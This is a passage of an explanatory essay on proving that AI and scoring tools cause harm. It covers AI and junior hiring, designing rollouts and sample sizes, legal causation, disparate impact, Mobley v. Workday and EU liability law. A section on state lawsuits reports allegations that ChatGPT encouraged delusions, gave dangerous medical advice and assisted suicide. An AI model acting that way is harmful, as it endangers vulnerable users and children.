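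This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, and it shows how useful a record of uptake is. However, about 40% of workers in the comparison group had used a chatbot at work, even though their employers did nothing to promote them, compared with 93% where employers encouraged their use and provided both tools and training. The study would also miss an effect that reached every employer, for example if firms without chatbots stopped hiring juniors because they expected to need fewer of them. Its data end in December 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then.

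By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes a British study which found that firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior jobs. However, this study also measured exposure rather than adoption.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The payroll figures may not hold for the whole country, since ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. In the American Community Survey, a government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in ADP's data. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial firms. The results differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The Dallas Fed, using a different national survey, also finds some decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs but little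 sign of wider disruption.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use survey data to August 2026 and find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This conflicts less with the payroll data than it seems to, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also use the previous four years as their baseline, which would already include any harm that began in 2023.

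The newest figures come from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. In November 2026, the report estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate. The report lists interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed trend. If the underlying growth of white-collar work had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, for whatever reason, the whole shortfall would disappear.

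Remote work is still a serious rival explanation, since it may make junior staff harder to train. Using online career profiles and job postings, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same model on payroll data, the link with AI exposure remained and the link with remote work disappeared.

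The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Hardly anyone in the debate claims that AI has caused job losses across the economy so far, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as descriptive, not causal. AI probably explains little of the decline in 2022 and early 2023. It is a much more plausible explanation for the widening gap since 2024, which kept growing while interest rates stopped rising and then fell, and while the tools became far more capable. But remote work and disrupted schooling also affect young office workers most, and a comparison by exposure to AI can't separate their effects from AI's.

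### Arranging a comparison in advance

Nobody can now run the experiment that would settle this, but a single agency or firm can still run one on its own tool if it makes a few arrangements before switching it on.

An agency should first save several years of decisions from before the tool and write down the rules for counting them. In Kentucky, Albright had less than three months of earlier data under the same checklist. In Allegheny County, investigations rose in one set of files but not in another that used different counting rules. Running the new tool on the old cases also helps, because researchers can later find the people who would have received a high score and see how staff treated them without the score.

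Once the tool is in use, the agency should log the score, what the user saw, and the decision separately for every case, because they can easily differ. A model may produce a 72 while the screen shows only "high" or, if there is a fault, nothing. After a fault in Allegheny showed staff some wrong scores, researchers could study how staff reacted only because they could recover both the correct and the displayed scores. The log should also include the date and the model version, since a vendor's update is in effect a new tool.

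For a chatbot, the important thing to record is whether anyone used it on the case. Staff may use one on their own phones, which a log of the official system would miss, so the agency would have to ask them, as the Danish researchers did.

Few agencies can install a tool everywhere on the same day, so a lottery can decide which offices wait. Suppose a state has 12 offices. It could draw three at random to start in January, three in April and three in July, and leave the last three without the tool until the following year. Each new group can then be compared with the offices still waiting. If managers choose the order instead, the keenest offices will probably go first, and the results of their enthusiasm will look like an effect of the tool.

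Offices that already have the tool are a bad comparison group, because its effect on them may still be changing. Suppose the tool raises detention by 6 points at first, but the effect fades to 2 as judges gradually return toward their earlier practice. If a second group of offices adopts the tool while the effect is fading in the first, detention rises by 6 points in the second group and falls by 4 in the first. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of 10 points, even though the tool never raised detention by more than 6.

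Once the last office in a staggered rollout adopts the tool, no office is left for comparison, so nobody can measure slow effects. The agency can preserve a comparison for as long as it is willing by withholding the tool from a random tenth of cases or from a few offices. This is uncomfortable if the tool turns out to help people, so the agency should set a date in advance to review the results and decide whether to keep withholding the tool.

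The agency should also state beforehand which outcomes it will measure, which groups it will compare and what "without the tool" means. Testing 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of finding at least one "effect" of a tool that does nothing. Publishing the plan first lets outsiders check that nobody picked the outcome after seeing the results. In the Colorado trial, a fuller plan could have specified how to combine the parts of the harm index.

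None of this works if the records are gone, like those the FHA destroyed. An agency's contract with a vendor should require both parties to keep the log, each version of the model, the cutoffs and the lottery order for longer than the harm might take to appear. These files hold sensitive information about people, so access to them needs limits, but deleting them removes evidence that someone with a complaint would need.

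### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a tool is used in decisions that go one way 60% of the time, and the agency wants to be able to detect a change of 2 percentage points. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tool does nothing and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting the change if it is real. With cases assigned one by one, the number needed in each arm, with and without the tool, is roughly

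n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × 2p(1 − p) / d<sup>2</sup> = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0004 ≈ 9,400,

where p is the starting rate and d is the change. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. By the same formula, a trial the size of Dane County's interim sample, with about 945 people in each half, could reliably detect only changes of about 6 points in such a rate.

A change in the gap between two groups is harder to detect. The agency must estimate four rates instead of two, one for each group in each arm, and the errors in all four add up. With equal-sized groups, it needs about 18,800 cases for each rate, which is four times the total needed to compare two rates. If one group is small, the total rises steeply because it depends on 1/[s(1 − s)], where s is the smaller group's share of cases.

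| Change to detect, from a rate of about 60% | Cases needed in all |
|---|---|
| 2 points in the overall rate | 18,800 |
| 1 point in the overall rate | 75,000 |
| 2 points in the gap, equal-sized groups | 75,000 |
| 2 points in the gap, smaller group 10% of cases | 209,000 |
| 2 points in the gap, smaller group 4% of cases | 490,000 |

The last row matches the share of Black children in the Colorado trial. That trial included 4,681 children in all, too few to have a realistic chance of detecting a 2-point change in how differently the county treated Black children and other children.

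Low uptake also increases the number of cases a trial needs. If staff look at the score in only half of cases, a 2-point effect on those cases is a 1-point effect overall, and detecting it takes four times as many cases.

Assigning whole offices, as in a staggered rollout, requires even more cases, because cases from the same office resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per office and ρ measures the resemblance. With 500 cases per office and a ρ of just 0.01, the multiplier is 6, and the 9,400 cases in each arm become about 56,000, from 113 offices. Data from before the rollout can greatly reduce the number needed, because researchers can use them to subtract lasting differences between offices. They can't make up for having very few offices. If a lottery picks three out of six to go first, there are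 only 20 possible draws, so even if those three offices then show the three largest increases, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

A county that decides 3,000 cases a year would need more than six years to reach the number of cases in even the first row of the table. Counties that buy the same tool could reach that number much sooner by pooling their cases, if they agree on what to log and how to count it before any of them starts.

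## What proof of causation do courts and regulators ask for?

Unlike a researcher, a court has to decide for one side even when the evidence is inconclusive, and it then decides against the party with the burden of proof. In most US civil cases, the person who claims to have been harmed has that burden and must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

The usual test is but-for causation, under which a tool caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Statisticians make the same comparison, but they average over many cases, while a court often has to make it for one person.

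Courts sometimes accept a decision-maker's own account of what would have happened. Eric Loomis challenged his Wisconsin prison sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the state supreme court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge's statement is weak evidence, even if it was sincere. Scores and recommendations changed many decisions in Virginia and Kentucky, and the judges there probably couldn't have said which ones.

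### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose a railroad's engine starts a fire that merges with a fire of unknown origin, and the two burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire passes the but-for test, because the house would have burned down without that fire.

The same thing happens when two agencies exclude the same districts. Suppose a mortgage insurer and a mapping agency each cause lenders to avoid 60 districts of a city, and 50 of those districts are the same. Lenders therefore avoid 70 districts. Without one of the agencies, they would have served 10 more districts, the ones that agency alone excluded. Without both, they would have served all 70. If a court applies the but-for test to one agency at a time, neither caused the exclusion of the 50 shared districts.

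Statistical designs have the same limitation because they estimate but-for effects. Researchers who compared mapped with unmapped districts would find no effect from the map wherever the insurer excluded both.

US injury law can treat something as a cause of harm even if another cause would have produced the same harm alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court let a jury hold a railroad liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, treats two events as causes of a harm if each would have been enough to produce it alone.

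Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) and Richard Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) developed a more general answer. In Wright's version, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The railroad's fire, the wind and the dry timber were together enough to burn the house down, but the wind and timber alone would not have been. The railroad's fire was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the other fire.

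But if the railroad's fire destroys the house an hour before the other fire arrives, the later fire is not a cause, although it would have been enough to destroy the house. Philosophers call this preemption. HOLC's maps may often have been like the later fire, since the FHA was already avoiding the same districts and few private lenders are known to have seen the maps. To tell whether the maps were a redundant cause or played no part, a court would need evidence that someone used them.

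Courts don't always relax the but-for test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and no expert could say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to hold the dealer responsible for the death, but left open what would happen if the heroin alone had been enough to kill him. Congress relaxed the test in 1991 for workers who allege intentional discrimination by an employer. They have to show only that race, sex or another protected trait was a motivating factor in the employer's decision. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but doesn't have to pay damages.

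### Disparities that a policy did not create

US law also covers some unintentional discrimination under the term "disparate impact", which refers to a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Arnold and colleagues used the term differently, for a gap in release rates between equally risky defendants.

The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which an employer required a high school diploma without showing that it helped anyone do the job. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, which had not caused this gap in schooling but had made jobs depend on having a diploma.

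Under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, a plaintiff must identify a particular practice that causes a disparity, unless the parts of the decision process can't be separated. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary. Even if the employer does, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

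The plaintiff compares how different groups fare under the same practice, and doesn't have to compare it with the earlier practice or show a disparity in the final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, but the Supreme Court held that these promotion rates were no defense to a claim about the test. So an employer that replaced biased recruiters with an equally biased model could be liable, even though a difference-in-differences study would show no change.

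Housing plaintiffs may have to prove more. In Dallas, over 92% of the apartments built with a tax credit for low-income housing were in census tracts where white residents were a minority. A nonprofit sued the state agency that handed out the credits. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. But it also set a "robust causality requirement" to protect defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". The nonprofit lost when the case returned to the trial court. It had objected to the officials' general use of discretion, and the judge found that it hadn't identified a specific policy or shown that one caused the disparity.

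Appeals courts disagree about what robust causality means when the disparity is older than the policy. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), the same nonprofit sued landlords who refused tenants with federal housing vouchers, most of whom were Black. A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim, partly because the nonprofit hadn't alleged what Dallas's racial makeup was before the landlords adopted the policy or how it had changed since. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove legal residence in the United States. The trial court attributed the disparity to the large share of undocumented immigrants who were Latino, not to the policy, but the Fourth Circuit reversed.

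The Fifth Circuit's request for a before-and-after comparison makes sense if the alleged harm is a segregated city, because a landlord can't have caused segregation that was already there, but much less sense if the harm is the refusal to rent. Under the same reasoning, Duke Power could have defended its diploma rule by pointing out that the gap in schooling existed before the rule.

### Mobley v. Workday

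In the most closely watched US case about a scoring tool, the court has not yet decided whether the tool caused anyone's rejection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its recruiting software. The court dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed.

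In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability discrimination claim go ahead in *Mobley v. Workday*, according to HR Dive. She dismissed a race claim, which concerned Asian American applicants according to Sellers (2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), but Black applicants' claims remain. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal early against her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

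Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this. If it were true, copying past hiring would not in itself be a defense, because the employer would still have to justify the practice.

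On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up an existing group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that for most of the group there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

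In the Workday case, the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison shows little about the software's effect because most applications fail anyway. Employers using Workday's system received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, a failure rate of over 90%. If the AI raised the failure rate for older applicants from 92% to 95%, most of them would report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer. A useful test would compare success rates by age at the two kinds of employer, or at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

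The plaintiffs may not be able to get the records for that test. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a May 29, 2026 order that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. The court also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, but some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs did obtain don't include age.

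### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order's effect depends on whether the liability comes from a statute or only from an agency's rules.

Disparate impact liability under Title VI, which bars discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, came from agency rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Transportation Department dropped its own version in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)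 reports that the Education Department followed in July. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can't sue under such rules, so they can't take over enforcement from the agencies.

In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule, effective July 21, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability. A lawsuit to overturn the rule is pending, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Lenders that use scoring models rarely leave such evidence.

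In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed removing its disparate-impact rules and leaving the matter to the courts (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). The rules were still in place in late April (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, 2026). Removing them would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*. Disparate-impact claims under Title VII are even more secure, because Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced in guidance that they would continue to enforce state and federal civil rights protections (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026).

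Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue over jobs and housing, but they lose the help of federal regulators, who can examine a bank's files before anyone complains. Mobley's lawyers, by contrast, have spent years asking for data.

### When European courts presume causation

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes some harms easier to prove and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. Claimants don't need to show that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

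A court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For example, if an insulin app is known to calculate doses that are too high and a user collapses from low blood sugar, the court would presume that the defect caused the collapse. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. This second presumption matters most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, not just find it more likely than not.

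Claimants who present a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant must still prove the causal link or qualify for one of the other presumptions. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it can't reduce its liability to the victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage.

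However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and lost data. Its preamble says that discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves trigger liability, so someone denied a job or a loan because of a biased score can't rely on it.

In some fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 would have let courts presume that a company's fault had influenced an AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. Its preamble also excluded cases where a person took the system's advice into account and then made the decision. The proposal would therefore have offered little help to a defendant whose judge had read a risk score. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because no agreement was in sight,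 and it did so later that year.

### Proving harm to one person

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

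A state that sues over misleading safety claims generally has to show that the claims were likely to deceive consumers, not that the product injured a particular person. A family that sues over a death it blames on a chatbot has to prove the injury and its cause, and even a good estimate of the chatbot's average effect might not be enough to prove that it caused that death.

Suppose a study found that 15 in every 100,000 heavy users of a chatbot have a severe mental health crisis each year, and that without it 10 would have. Among a million heavy users, that is 50 extra crises a year, which a regulator should take very seriously. But only 5 of every 15 crises are extra. If R is how many times higher the risk is with the chatbot, the extra share is

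(R − 1)/R = (1.5 − 1)/1.5 = 33%.

Among people exposed to a hazard, the share of cases it caused passes 50% only if exposure more than doubles the risk. Some US courts have required a doubling when plaintiffs rely on statistics alone, as the Ninth Circuit did in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a drug for morning sickness.

The rule can be too strict, because the study measures a net effect. The chatbot may have prevented 3 of the 10 crises that would have happened without it and caused 8 new ones, which also gives a total of 15. It would then have caused 8 of the 15, or 53%, and a randomly chosen victim's claim would be more likely true than not. The study alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the chatbot caused 5 crises and prevented none.

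Individual cases come with evidence that a population study lacks. A transcript may show that a person described a plan, that the chatbot encouraged it, and that the person acted an hour later. This is strong evidence that the person took up the chatbot's encouragement, but it doesn't show what they would have done without the chatbot or with a safer version of it. The comparison with a safer version is often the more relevant one in a claim about a defective product. Lawyers also naturally select transcripts that ended in harm, so judging how much the chatbot's replies mattered would require similar conversations in which it responded better.

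### Who loses when the evidence is missing?

The table compares the legal standards with a statistical study.

| | Who has to prove what | Usual baseline | If records are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate impact in hiring | The applicant proves that a practice caused a disparity, then the employer has to justify it | Other groups facing the same practice | The applicant usually loses |
| EU discrimination law | The applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, then the employer has to disprove it | Other groups facing the same practice | The burden may shift to the employer |
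| EU product liability | The injured person proves defect, damage and causal link, with help from presumptions | The product without the defect | The court presumes a defect if the company defies a disclosure order |
| Trial or difference-in-differences | The researcher supports a claimed effect | The same people or places without the tool | There may be no estimate |

US federal courts seldom punish a company for missing electronic records. A judge can tell a jury to presume that lost files were unfavorable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. This remedy doesn't help a plaintiff if nobody created the records. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), the plaintiff requested group-membership data to evaluate bias. The judge accepted Workday's statement that it had no such data and denied the request.

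European discrimination law makes it easier to challenge an opaque system. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The EU's Court of Justice required the employer to prove that the system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to find out who got the job, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count toward a presumption of discrimination.

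Courts may also fall back on general evidence about a tool when they can't examine how it treated one person. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) describes this happening in *Loomis* and in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey case about DNA-matching software. By one estimate, reverse engineering that software would have taken up to eight and a half years. The description doesn't fit *Pickett* well, since the court ordered prosecutors to give the defense access to the source code. A tool that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one defendant, and even the full code wouldn't show whether a judge acted on the output.

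Courts and researchers also differ in how much certainty they require. Suppose a study estimates that a score raised detention by 3 points, with a standard error of 2. Researchers would call this statistically insignificant. But if the design is sound and every effect size seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 93% chance that the score raised detention, which is far above the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. But US courts often borrow the researchers' standard. Since the 1970s, many judges in discrimination cases have looked for a disparity of at least two or three standard deviations.

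The law can also require organizations to check their tools, whether or not anyone can prove harm. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that Canada's prison service used psychological and risk assessments that nobody had validated for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the service had breached its legal duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that its information was accurate. Ewert didn't have to prove that the scores were wrong. But his constitutional claim of discrimination failed because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.
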